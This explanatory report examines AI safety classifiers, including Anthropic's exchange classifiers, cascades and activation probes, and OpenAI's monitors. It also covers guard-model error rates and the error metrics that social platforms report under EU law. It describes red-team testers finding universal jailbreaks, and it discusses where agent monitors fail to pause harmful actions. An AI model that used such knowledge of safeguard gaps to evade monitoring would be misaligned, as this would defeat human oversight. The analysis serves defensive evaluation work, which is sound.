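| Exchange, held back | The request and the finished answer | The whole answer, then the check | Nothing |
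| Exchange, streamed | The request and the answer so far | Almost nothing extra | Everything up to that point |

### Testing an exchange classifier

Anthropic's 2025 system used separate input and output classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published by Cunningham and colleagues in January 2026, reports that further testing found ways past it, some of which worked because the output classifier wasn't given the request. Two of the methods also made the model less useful to an attacker, cutting Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of very hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. The team still worried that somebody would find a method that reduced accuracy less.

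It replaced the pair with one exchange classifier, which checks the request first and then the answer, in small batches of tokens as the model writes. Prompt caching stores the work already done on earlier text, which avoids reprocessing the whole exchange at each check. For a 1,000-token request and a 400-token answer checked every 50 tokens, rereading everything at each of the eight checks would mean processing 9,800 tokens instead of 1,400.

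The exchange classifier needed no special training. The team took its input classifier, built from the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, and gave it the answers as well. This used 50% more computing power than the old system, because that system used an even smaller model to classify answers.

The team then paid outside testers to attack both systems. It had set each to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, so that neither could look stronger just by blocking more. Testers again looked for a universal jailbreak, this time for eight forbidden questions about weapons. The team counted a method as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it worked on more than five of the eight. As in 2025, an answer had to contain at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the old system and 2 in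 226,000 against the exchange classifier.

Cunningham and colleagues describe this as 2.2 times fewer per attempt (their own rates give 2.1), but the counts are small. At the old system's rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about 4.2 vulnerabilities, and if such discoveries occur at random, the chance of finding two or fewer would be about one in five. Because the old rate is itself uncertain, being based on only 13 discoveries, the chance is nearer one in four. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is weak evidence on its own.

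The comparison also calls for caution because the two systems guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, although the team argues that this matters little. Query counts are also an imperfect measure of effort, since one tester may send thousands of queries while developing a single method, and an unskilled tester makes any filter look better. Testers found four methods that got answers to all eight questions under the old system, after an average of 27 hours of work by their own estimates. They found one that did so against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

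### What a cascade costs

To reduce computation, the team built a cascade. A small classifier reads every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which decides whether to block them. Many false alarms from the small classifier are acceptable because each leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

The cost of a two-stage cascade is

cost per exchange = *c*₁ + *e* · *c*₂

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of running the first and second stages once and *e* is the share of exchanges that the first stage sends on. Suppose the second stage costs $1 per thousand exchanges. Running it on a million exchanges would cost $1,000. In the cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first stage cost about a third as much as the second and sent on about 10% of traffic. With these proportions, a million exchanges cost $333 for the first stage and $100 for the second, or $433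 in all.

The first stage accounts for 77% of that bill. Even if it passed nothing to the next stage, the operator would still pay $333, so making it more selective would save little. A cheaper first stage would save much more.

The new system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. The cascade accounts for only part of the saving, because the team had also rebuilt the second stage from a newer model, and that change alone cut the stage's compute to a third.

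A cascade also misses every harmful exchange that its first stage does not send on. If the first stage sends on 98% of harmful exchanges and the second stage catches 95% of those, the system catches about 93%, and improving the second stage cannot raise that above 98%. The team therefore set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of its recorded attacks.

Testers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries to the cascade, almost exactly the same rate as for the exchange classifier. No method from the paid programme got the model to answer all the questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. According to a footnote, experts working outside the programme found universal methods, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

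### Reading the model's own activations

A probe uses little enough computation to serve as the first stage, because it reuses work the main model has already done. When a language model processes a token, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers, and normally discards them after use. A probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results, which gives a score for whether the exchange is harmful.

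Cunningham and colleagues join the activations from all layers at token *t* into one list, *ψ*ₜ. The probe's raw score is

*z*ₜ = *W* · *ψ*ₜ + *b*

where *W* holds the learned weights and *b* is a learned constant. Raw scores jump about from word to word, so during training the team averages each one with its neighbours over the last *M* tokens and converts the average into a probability:

*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / *M*

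*p*ₜ = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z̄*ₜ))

The best results came with *M* at about 16. Suppose that 15 tokens in a row score −4 and the next, perhaps the name of a chemical, scores +20. That token alone would look like certain harm, but the average of the 16 is −2.5, a probability of about 8%, so the answer continues. If all 16 tokens scored +2, the probability would be about 88%. The probe therefore responds mostly to whole passages rather than stray words. In live use, the team replaces the window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because the system then stores only one number between tokens.

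The training penalty also gives some tokens more weight than others:

loss = Σ *w*ₜ · BCE(*y*, *p*ₜ), with *w*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(*z̄*ₛ/τ)

As before, BCE is the penalty for a wrong prediction and *y* is the label of the whole exchange. The sums start at token *M*, where the first full window ends. The constant τ controls how sharply the weights favour high scores, and the team set it to 1.

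The weights help when two answers share the same harmless opening but only one goes on to become dangerous. Because their labels differ, an ordinary penalty would push the probe to predict a 50% chance of danger throughout the opening. With the weights, tokens that the probe scores as harmless hardly count, so its score can stay low until the dangerous content appears. A confident false alarm counts heavily, because one alarm ends the answer. The probe performed worse when the team trained it with a version of the 2025 penalty instead.

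On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human testers, the probe's attack success rate was about 1.4%, lower than that of the cascade's small first-stage classifier and almost as low as that of the larger second-stage one. The probe also takes very little computation to run. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, the team calculates that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

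But the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did. That is tolerable in a first stage, though it would be a serious fault in a filter that blocks people. The operator also needs access to the model's activations, which customers who use a model through an API usually don't have. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI trains and tunes its version separately for each one.

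Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the research, claims that probes are harder to fool because an attacker has less control over a model's internal state than over its words. This is plausible, but most of the paper's tests of probes use old, recorded attacks that nobody had designed to beat a probe. A second claim, that probes and ordinary classifiers detect different things, is better supported. On the recorded attacks, the scores of a probe and an ordinary classifier agreed less than those of two ordinary classifiers, and averaging a probe with a classifier worked better than using either alone.

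### The combined system

The final version puts these parts together to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe watches every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then blends the two scores:

*z*(final) = 0.55 · *z*(probe) + 0.45 · *z*(classifier)

Between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues ran the two-stage system in shadow deployment, where it judged live traffic without affecting what users saw. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05%, or one query in 2,000, counting both correct and mistaken flags. The second stage therefore cleared about 99% of what the probe sent it. In the dollar example, with a nearly free first stage and 5.5% escalation, a million exchanges cost about $55 instead of $433, an eightfold saving that matches the factor the paper reports.

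Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this version and found one high-risk vulnerability. No method produced answers to all eight questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals in live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
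| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system needs by far the least computing power, but the two versions before it refused fewer requests. Anthropic prefers to compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 study, and reports a drop of 87%. When the team rebuilt the old design for this comparison, it refused 0.073% of requests, which makes the drop about a third. Most of the improvement since 2025 probably came from better models, data and thresholds rather than from the classifier's placement.

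The evidence for reading the whole exchange looks stronger when the three newer systems are combined. Testers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, whereas at the old rate they would have found between 18 and 19. Even allowing for uncertainty in the old rate, a gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in twenty. However, the team changed the rules of the testing programme while it was running. It gave testers sample questions with their marking schemes, which should have helped them, but it also cut the rewards for methods that answered only some of the questions, so fewer people may have looked for them.

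Anthropic puts the extra computing at about 1% when the system guards Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version. Such percentages depend on the main model as well as on the filter, because the same classifier adds a smaller percentage when the main model is larger.

### OpenAI's monitor for biology and cybersecurity

GPT-6 Astra has a cascade too, covering biological and chemical risks and cyberattacks. According to OpenAI, a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns one of these subjects. If it does, a safety reasoner, a model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, classifies the answer using a written list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high.

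OpenAI's first stage looks for a topic, while Anthropic trained its first stage to look for attempts to get past the safeguards. A topic should be easier to recognise than a bad intention, but looking for one means sending on many innocent conversations, since a pupil's question about cell division is as much about biology as a question about modifying a virus. Each of these conversations then needs a check by a model that reasons before it decides, which takes more computing.

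The system card includes an outside test of the biology safeguards by SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risk. The guarded version of Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. These results cover the model's own refusals as well as the monitor's, so they don't show how much the cascade contributed.

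For agents, OpenAI also runs a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning and actions without delaying its work. The monitor looks for signs that the agent is exceeding its instructions, and it can pause or end the conversation. OpenAI concedes that harmful actions can happen before the monitor intervenes. Some customers connect to the model in ways that don't link one request to the next, so the monitor can send an alert but can't pause the conversation.

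### How long guard models take

*REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) timed a range of guard models and scored them on the same tests. The score here is F1 for judging requests, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Guard model | Time per check (milliseconds) | F1 on requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) | 29 | 68.8 |
| RealGuard (8 billion) | 57 | 82.8 |
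| Llama Guard 4 (12 billion) | 62 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion, loose labels) | 64 | 83.7 |
| WildGuard | 74 | 77.8 |
| GuardReasoner (8 billion) | 792 | 81.0 |

GuardReasoner is slow because it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and the reasoning doesn't seem to justify the delay in these tests. Qwen3Guard answers directly, takes less than a tenth of the time and scores higher, though its score drops to 76.5 with stricter labels. Reasoning may still help with a long custom policy, which these benchmarks don't test.

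RealGuard, the team's own model, replaces the written reasoning with a few internal steps. If somebody needs an explanation later, a separate small model can produce one in about 245 more milliseconds. This arrangement is sensible because a blocked user or an auditor may want reasons, but nobody asks for them after most checks.

Published delays are hard to compare. Chen gives roughly 200 to 600 milliseconds for models like Llama Guard and WildGuard, several times what Liu and colleagues measured. They ran eight inputs at once and reported the time per input. If they divided the time for the whole batch by eight, a single user would have waited eight times as long as the reported figure, about 230 milliseconds for Llama Guard 3 and 590 for WildGuard, both within Chen's range. Differences in hardware could also explain the gap. An operator should time the guard on its own machines, one request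 at a time and at the busiest hour.

A system can also have a short average delay and still be slower than a simpler design. In Chen's cascade, a simple program on an ordinary processor settled 123 of 130 test requests and sent the other seven to a larger model on a specialised chip. The average wait was 42 milliseconds, and 95% of requests finished within 76. But the simple program took about 39 milliseconds, while the larger model took only about 22. The cascade saved time on the expensive chip but made most users wait longer than if every request had gone straight to the larger model.

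### What platforms save by waiting

A social platform can check a post hours after it appears, if the platform accepts that some people will see the post before then. A chat answer has only one reader, who receives 100 tokens in the first two seconds if the model produces 50 tokens a second.

Delaying classification saves money because a platform can check popular posts first and skip those that nobody opens. It can also put many posts into one request to a language model and pay for the instructions once. Anthropic's guide to content moderation recommends such batches when decisions needn't be immediate, but warns that large batches may slightly lower the quality of the decisions.

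The same guide estimates the cost of screening a billion posts a month, each 100 characters long. At 3.5 characters per token, this comes to 28.6 billion input tokens. The guide assumes that the model flags 3% of posts and writes 50 tokens about each flagged post, which adds 1.5 billion output tokens. It puts the cost at $2,590 a month with Claude 3 Haiku, a small model that is now old. This appears to be a mistake, because the calculation charges for only 2.86 billion input tokens. The corrected cost is $9,025 a month.

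Prices change often, so the formula is more useful than any total:

monthly cost = 28,600 × input price + 1,500 × output price

At $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, for example, classifying a billion posts would cost $36,100, or less than a hundredth of a cent per post.

This estimate leaves out the classifier's instructions. A short policy of 200 tokens is about seven times as long as the average post in the example. At the same price, sending it with every post would add $200,000 a month, and sending it once for every hundred posts would add $2,000. A classifier that learned its rule in training avoids this expense, which partly offsets the trouble of retraining it.

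Conversations with an AI model are much longer than these posts, and live checks can't wait for a large batch to fill. Screening a billion exchanges of 1,400 tokens each would cost $1.4 million at $1 per million input tokens, before counting any instructions. If a probe handled all but 5.5% of them, the bill would fall to about $77,000. An operator that rents its model and can't read the activations would have to pay for a separate first stage. If that stage cost a third as much per token as the main classifier and sent 10% of traffic on to it, the bill would be about $607,000.

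## Measuring error rates and comparing them with platforms

Anthropic's probe-based system flagged 0.05% of requests in live traffic. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of what people posted on Facebook and Instagram in that quarter. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic counted every flag, correct or mistaken, from a filter for a narrow set of dangers, while Meta counted only mistaken removals under all its rules. Neither percentage measures how much harmful material got through.

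### What platforms and AI developers count

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* uses the same measures for each policy area. Prevalence is the estimated share of all content views that are views of rule-breaking content. The proactive rate is the percentage of violating content Meta acted on that it found before anyone reported it. Meta also counts the decisions that users appealed and the posts it restored.

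The proactive rate is easy to mistake for recall. Suppose 1,000 posts on a platform break a rule. Software finds and removes 520 of them, moderators remove another 50 after users report them, and nobody notices the remaining 430. The proactive rate is 520 out of 570, or 91%, but the software's recall is 520 out of 1,000, or 52%. If users reported fewer posts and moderators removed only 20 as a result, the proactive rate would rise to 96% even though the software had not improved.

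Meta has published figures close to both of these. It claims a proactive rate above 90% for most types of violation and gave a recall of 52% for Facebook's automated moderation in the European Union, as Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) report in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*.

AI developers have no audience whose views and complaints they could count. They publish the share of requests that their filters flag, or the share of sessions in which the system falls back to a less capable model. They also publish benchmark scores and the number of failures that paid testers found. With recall *r*, false positive rate *f* and base rate *b*, the flag rate is

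flag rate = *rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)

It therefore adds the classifier's successes to its mistakes, and only somebody who reads the flagged texts can separate them.

### How the base rate changes the meaning of a flag

Take a classifier with 95% recall and a false positive rate of 0.05%, and run it on a million texts.

| | If 1 text in 100,000 is harmful | If 1 text in 1,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|
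| Harmful texts | 10 | 1,000 |
| Harmful texts flagged | 9.5 | 950 |
| Harmless texts flagged | 500 | 500 |
| Precision | About 2% | About 66% |
| Flag rate | 0.051% | 0.145% |

The two columns differ only in base rate, so if a developer publishes its classifier's precision without the base rate, the figure mostly reflects the makeup of its traffic.

The flag rate is little help in measuring how many harmful texts the classifier misses. If it missed all ten at the lower base rate, its flag rate would be 0.050% instead of 0.051%, a difference too small to notice on a dashboard. A low flag rate does imply a low false positive rate, because a filter that flags 0.05% of all requests can't wrongly flag much more than 0.05% of the harmless ones.

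*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.879 for one detector of AI agents under an attacker's control. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. With a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, and attacks making up 2% of cases, the detector's precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. If attacks made up 0.1% of cases, its precision would be 0.4%. This implies that the detector flagged about a fifth of harmless cases, which few people would guess from its AUROC.

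The detector's precision also depends on the kind of harmless material. At the 2% attack rate, it was 11.7% when all the harmless cases were ordinary and 3.9% when they were all deliberately difficult. A company whose users often ask innocent questions about poisons or malware should expect results closer to those for the difficult cases.

AUROC can also stay almost constant while error rates at a fixed threshold change sharply. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports tests in which researchers updated the main model but kept the probe and its threshold unchanged. In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although no AUROC in the main tests moved by more than 0.0058. The probe still ranked texts in nearly the same order, but many more harmless ones scored above the threshold. An operator should therefore measure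 error rates at the threshold it uses.

### From one request to a whole session

A rate per request looks small because each request is small. If a classifier flags each request with probability *q*, and flags are independent, the chance of at least one flag in a session of *n* requests is

1 − (1 − *q*)*ⁿ*

At a flag rate of 0.1%, a session of 50 requests has a 4.9% chance of at least one flag. Over 20 such sessions, or 1,000 requests, the chance rises to 63%. A developer that reports fallbacks per session, as Anthropic does for Fable 5, will therefore publish a larger percentage than one that reports flags per request, even if their filters are equally strict.

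Converting a per-session flag rate to a per-request rate requires knowing how many requests each session contained. A rate of 5% per session corresponds to about 0.1% per request if sessions average 50 requests, but about 0.5% if they average 10. At the 0.1% rate, an agent that makes 500 requests per job would trigger at least one flag in 39% of jobs. If each flag stops the job, a filter that hardly any chat users notice would make the agent unreliable.

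In practice, false flags cluster by user. A research chemist may get several in an afternoon, while a novelist may get none all year. In 1,000 sessions of 50 requests each, a 0.1% false-flag rate produces about 50 flags. If they fall at random, they affect about 49 sessions, but if they come five at a time, they affect only 10. Clustering therefore reduces the share of sessions affected but makes those sessions much worse for the people in them. Counting affected sessions and users directly is safer for an operator than calculating them from the flag rate.

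The same conversion works for platforms. Meta's "less than 0.1%" is a rate per post, so a user who publishes 1,000 posts and comments could expect up to one wrongful removal.

### Meta's count of its own mistakes

In January 2025, when Meta relaxed its enforcement policy, it estimated that one or two of every ten removals might have been mistakes. By August, Meta claimed in its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%. Later that year, Meta began to publish its worldwide enforcement precision, which was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram in the third quarter.

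Meta sums this up by saying that about one in ten removals was wrong, or less than one in every 1,000 posts. Both rates count the same mistakes, but the second is much lower because it is a share of all posts, and Meta removed less than 1% of all content. The first rate is more useful to someone whose post was removed, because it estimates the chance that the post broke no rule, while the second is more useful to someone about to post, who wants to know the chance of a wrongful removal.

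One in ten is also the low end of Meta's January estimate, so a 75% fall in mistakes is hard to explain unless Meta removed much less. If a platform removes a million posts and 15% of the removals are wrong, it makes 150,000 mistakes. A 75% cut would leave 37,500. If 10% of removals are still wrong, the platform must now be removing only 375,000 posts, a drop of more than 60%.

This is only an illustration, since Meta's claim about mistakes covers the United States and its precision figure covers the world. But there is some evidence that removals fell. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed*, a Danish document on platform transparency, cites a finding by the organisation Digitalt Ansvar that Meta cut moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025. A platform can make fewer wrongful removals by removing less, so a count of mistakes should be reported with the total number of removals.

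Meta estimates precision from samples of the content it acted on. This is a sensible way to find wrongful removals, but it can't be used to estimate recall, because the samples contain none of the violating content that Meta missed.

Even carefully measured prevalence can change when the content doesn't. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram appeared to rise by about half in the last quarter of 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the rise to changes in how it trains reviewers and organises their work, which affected how they labelled the samples. Meta now plans to use AI tools to measure prevalence, so comparing figures from before and after that change will also require care.

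A quarterly average can also obscure a short rise in errors. In the same quarter, a bug more than doubled Meta's false positives for what the company calls "a very brief period", though Meta describes its rate of mistakes as otherwise consistent. If false positives had doubled for three days out of 92, the quarterly total would have risen by only about 3%. An AI developer's monthly flag rate could similarly obscure a short rise in false positives after a faulty update.

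### The figures that the EU requires

The EU's Digital Services Act is the most developed attempt to make platforms publish error rates. Article 15 requires providers to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Article 42 requires very large platforms, with at least 45 million users in the EU, to break the accuracy indicators down by official language. A common template now includes accuracy, precision and recall, and an explanation of how the platform calculated them. The first reports to use the template cover the second half of 2025.

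Trujillo and colleagues collected the figures of eight social platforms. Most of the figures are impressive, but the platforms can't all have measured the same kind of thing. Accuracy, precision and recall together determine the base rate of the material on which somebody measured them:

*b* = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − recall + recall × (1 − precision) / precision)

The top line is the share of all decisions that were wrong. The bottom line is the number of wrong decisions (misses and false positives) per violating item. The last column of this table applies the formula to the platforms' own figures.

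| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | About 1% or less |
| YouTube | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | No possible value |

Far fewer than 96% of TikTok videos break its rules, so TikTok presumably measured its software on videos that people or software had already flagged as suspicious. If so, its recall of 93.8% would mean that the software recognised most violations in that group, but would not show how well it finds violations among videos that had not been flagged. Facebook's 52% is much lower but may be more representative, because the implied base rate is low enough to come from a sample of ordinary posts.

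Snapchat's precision, recall and accuracy figures can't all describe a single set of decisions. The reported precision and recall imply an accuracy of at least about 89%, even allowing for rounding. Snapchat may have averaged over countries or types of violation, which can produce such a combination without any miscalculation.

YouTube reports the strangest figures, a recall of 0.15% for user videos and 99.96% for advertisements. Taken literally, the first figure means that its software misses more than 99.8% of violating user videos. A program that never removed anything would match YouTube's accuracy of 98.9%, since only about 1% of the items in the calculation were violations. YouTube seems more likely to have counted something unusual than to have software that does almost nothing, but readers can't tell from the headline figures.

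The breakdown by language is also incomplete. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave neither. X covered seven of the 24 official languages. A breakdown by language matters for AI services as well, because a classifier with a low overall error rate can still do badly in a language that few users write.

The EU also runs a public database in which platforms must record each moderation decision, so outsiders can compare it with the platforms' own transparency reports. The totals should match for decisions that platforms took on their own initiative under their own rules. YouTube reported 29.95 million such decisions for user content, but the database contains about 170,000. LinkedIn reported about 4 million and recorded 150,000 in the database. X reported near-perfect accuracy for its automated moderation but marked almost all its database entries as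 not automated.

Before the common template, *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) criticized many platforms for not explaining clearly how they compiled their statistics. The template usefully standardizes the columns, but platforms can still fill the same column with different measurements. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, trace part of this problem to the law, which doesn't define "accuracy". A platform may estimate it by reviewing a random sample of removals again, or by calculating the share of removals that nobody successfully appealed.

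The appeals-based definition is easy to apply but can greatly overstate accuracy. Suppose a platform removes a million posts and 100,000 of the removals are wrong. If 5% of the people whose posts were wrongly removed appeal and all of them win, the platform reverses 5,000 decisions. It could then report an accuracy of 99.5%, although only 90% of its removals were correct. It could raise the figure further by rejecting more appeals.

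### What successful appeals can prove

YouTube reinstated more videos after it shifted towards automated removal in 2020, so it made more mistakes that it later corrected. The share of removals that were wrong may not have risen, however, because YouTube may also have removed more videos or received more appeals per removal.

Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, propose a better use for such counts. A successful appeal is a removal that the platform itself admits was wrong, so the true number of wrongful removals must be at least as large as the number of successful appeals. If *R* is the number of reversals and *ε* is the share that weren't real admissions of error, such as posts restored out of goodwill, then

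wrongful removals ≥ (1 − *ε*)*R*

Reversals on appeal count towards the minimum even if people who appeal are unlike those who don't. If only angry or well-informed users appeal, the platform will reverse fewer decisions than it should.

In their invented example, a platform promises that at most 3% of its removals will be wrong. It removes a million posts and later reverses 47,000 of the removals, so at least 4.7% were wrong and the platform has missed its target. To dispute this, it would have to show that more than 36% of the reversals weren't real admissions of error. The platform misses its target as soon as it has reversed more than 30,000 removals, regardless of how many appeals are still waiting.

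User reports put a similar upper limit on recall. If the platform correctly removed at most a million posts and later confirmed that it had missed 140,000 others that users reported, its recall can't be higher than 1,000,000 out of 1,140,000, or 87.7%.

These checks can show only that a platform is doing badly, not that it is doing well. A platform with few successful appeals may make few mistakes, or it may have made appealing difficult. The reversals must also come from the removals that the target covers, and published totals often include others. Meta's count of restored posts, for example, includes mistakes it found without an appeal and posts it restored because circumstances had changed.

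Agarwal and colleagues found that comparing the number of reversals with the platform's own audit, instead of with a target, doesn't test moderation quality. If the software gets worse and the audit is accurate, the audit will show more errors, which raises the number of reversals that would look suspicious. The comparison therefore doesn't reveal the decline, even though users are worse off. A target fixed in advance avoids this problem, but the Digital Services Act doesn't require one. The argument is theoretical, and nobody has yet tried it on real records. The arithmetic is simple, so the main doubt is whether platforms would supply the numbers.

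An AI service that lets blocked users rephrase a request but not appeal has no reversed decisions to count. If its privacy rules allow it to keep both the requests it blocked and those it let through, it can draw random samples of each. This is more informative than waiting for complaints, but somebody would have to read a large number of texts.

### How many texts a test needs

As a rule of thumb, if a classifier makes no mistakes on *n* harmless texts, its false positive rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.05% therefore takes about 6,000 harmless texts without a single false alarm. *BACGUARD* (2026) describes a tool that stops people reading data they aren't authorised to see. The tool blocked none of 1,732 harmless requests, but the calculated upper limit on its false positive rate was still 0.22% (the rule of thumb gives 0.17%), so the true rate could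 be several times as high as 0.05%.

Recall is much harder to measure this way. In the earlier example with 10 harmful texts in a million, the classifier misses one in every two million texts, so a reviewer would have to read about two million unflagged texts to find a single miss. A decent estimate requires dozens of misses, so developers instead measure recall on benchmarks and on attacks by paid testers. Both are useful, but their harmful texts are only the ones somebody thought to write, and the share of each kind of harmful text in the test doesn't reflect its share of real traffic.

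### Guard models on harmless text

Independent tests of guard models give very different false positive rates, mostly because they define "harmless text" differently. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, or 1.83%. At that rate, about 60% of sessions of 50 harmless requests would contain at least one false flag, if the flags were independent. Of the 1,805 prompts, 1,000 came from OR-Bench, a test designed to provoke unnecessary refusals, and Llama Guard rejected 2.2% of those.

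Chen reports that guard models including Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard wrongly flagged 7.2% to 12.4% of prompts in XSTest, another set of harmless prompts containing alarming words. His own test, which is harder still, contains 238 legitimate questions about law and compliance, such as whether posting radical slogans abroad would be a crime under a particular article. A small general-purpose decision model with no training on such questions flagged 85 (35.7%), and another flagged 215 (90.3%). After training on similar questions, the first model flagged only one.

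One false alarm in 238 is 0.42%, but the sample is so small that the true rate could plausibly be from under 0.1% to about 2.3%. The training and test questions also came from the same collection. The result still shows that a keyword-driven classifier can become much better at a specialised subject, and that buyers should test a guard on the subjects their users ask about.

*TRACE* (2026), a benchmark published in August, compares 18 guard models on requests, the reasoning that models write before answering, and final answers. Llama Guard 2 and the ShieldGemma models had much higher false positive rates than miss rates. Llama Guard 3 and 4, WildGuard and several others erred mostly by missing harmful text. So an operator that upgraded from Llama Guard 2 to Llama Guard 3 might have received fewer user complaints and concluded that the new version was better, while more harmful text got through.

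A single score can hide whether a guard model's errors are mostly misses or false alarms. F1, the measure in many guard-model rankings, weights precision and recall equally. A guard with 90% recall and 60% precision has an F1 of 72, and so does a guard with 60% recall and 90% precision. The first suits a filter for weapon instructions, and the second suits a filter for rude language. F1 also depends on the share of harmful texts in the benchmark, because precision does. A guard that scores 80 on a test where half the texts are harmful could have a precision of 1% in live traffic, if harmful texts are rare there.

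The choice of labels can also change the ranking. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard did better on requests with loose labels than with strict ones, but Liu and colleagues found the reverse on answers, where it scored 81.3 with strict labels and 79.1 with loose ones. A vendor could truthfully advertise the better number for each task, but an operator would have to run the guard with two different settings to get both.

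Liu and colleagues and Chen each compare rival products with a guard of their own, which they are promoting. That doesn't make their measurements wrong, but a proposed system usually does well on the test its developers chose.

### Uber's production figures

Uber is one of the few companies that publish both false positives and misses from a working service. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that checks messages to and from the company's customer-facing AI agents. The filter blocks attacks and can also block requests outside an agent's job, such as a medical question to an assistant that books rides.

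The team built a benchmark of 2,180 labelled messages, many of them difficult. Some were valid requests for one agent that the team presented to another. On messages that didn't mix legitimate and forbidden requests, the best version of the filter wrongly blocked 3.6% of legitimate messages and let through 4.7% of those it should have blocked. Uber reports less than 1% wrongly blocked and less than 2% wrongly allowed in production.

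The improvement probably comes mostly from easier messages. Most people who open a travel assistant want to travel, so real traffic should contain fewer borderline cases than a benchmark designed to include them. The team's comparison of possible models for the filter also supports this explanation. The model it chose approved 99% to 100% of legitimate requests in three samples, but also 15% of a general set of attacks. A miss rate below 2% in production must therefore reflect a different set of attacks, a better written policy, or both.

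Uber doesn't give the number of messages behind its production percentages, which makes them less informative. If reviewers had found only 50 messages that the filter should have blocked, and it had blocked all 50, the rule of thumb would put the upper limit on the miss rate at 6%.

Uber's method of finding errors is better than its reporting. Pal and colleagues warn that neither the share of messages a filter blocks nor its rate of disagreement with an older version is an error rate. They ask a stronger model to judge the message against the agent's rules without showing it the filter's decision. People then review the cases where the two disagree, along with a sample of those where they agree. Without that sample, reviewers would miss mistakes that both models make. The team also keeps the examples that prompted a rule change separate from those it uses to test the change.

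Even a false-block rate "below 1%" could be noticeable in a long conversation. If a classifier checked ten questions and ten answers, each with an independent 1% chance of a false block, 18% of such conversations would contain at least one. A 1% rate may be acceptable for a ride-booking assistant, because conversations are short and users can book a ride without it, but it would be poor for a general chatbot, whose users may spend hours on one piece of work.

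### Who can check the figures

An outsider can repeat a benchmark test if the model and the test texts are public. Checking almost anything else requires records that only the operator has, although EU rules allow some cross-checks on platforms.

| What is measured | Per what unit | By whom | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of violations | Views of content | Platform | No, because the platform chooses and labels the sample |
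| Proactive rate | Violating items acted on | Platform | No |
| Successful appeals | Removals or appeals | Platform, after users complain | Partly, where a platform publishes matching counts |
| Enforcement precision | Removals | Platform | Appeals can contradict it but can't confirm it |
| Accuracy and recall under EU law | Decisions in a set the platform chooses | Platform | Only for consistency with its other figures |
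| Flag rate | Requests | AI developer | No |
| Fallback rate | Sessions | AI developer | No, though users may see their own fallbacks |
| Benchmark score | Texts in the test | Researchers or developers | Yes, if the model and texts are public |
| Failures found by testers | Queries or hours of testing | Developer and paid testers | Only if the developer admits outside testers |
| Production error rates, as at Uber | Reviewed messages | Operator | No |

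## Setting the threshold between missed harm and blocked users

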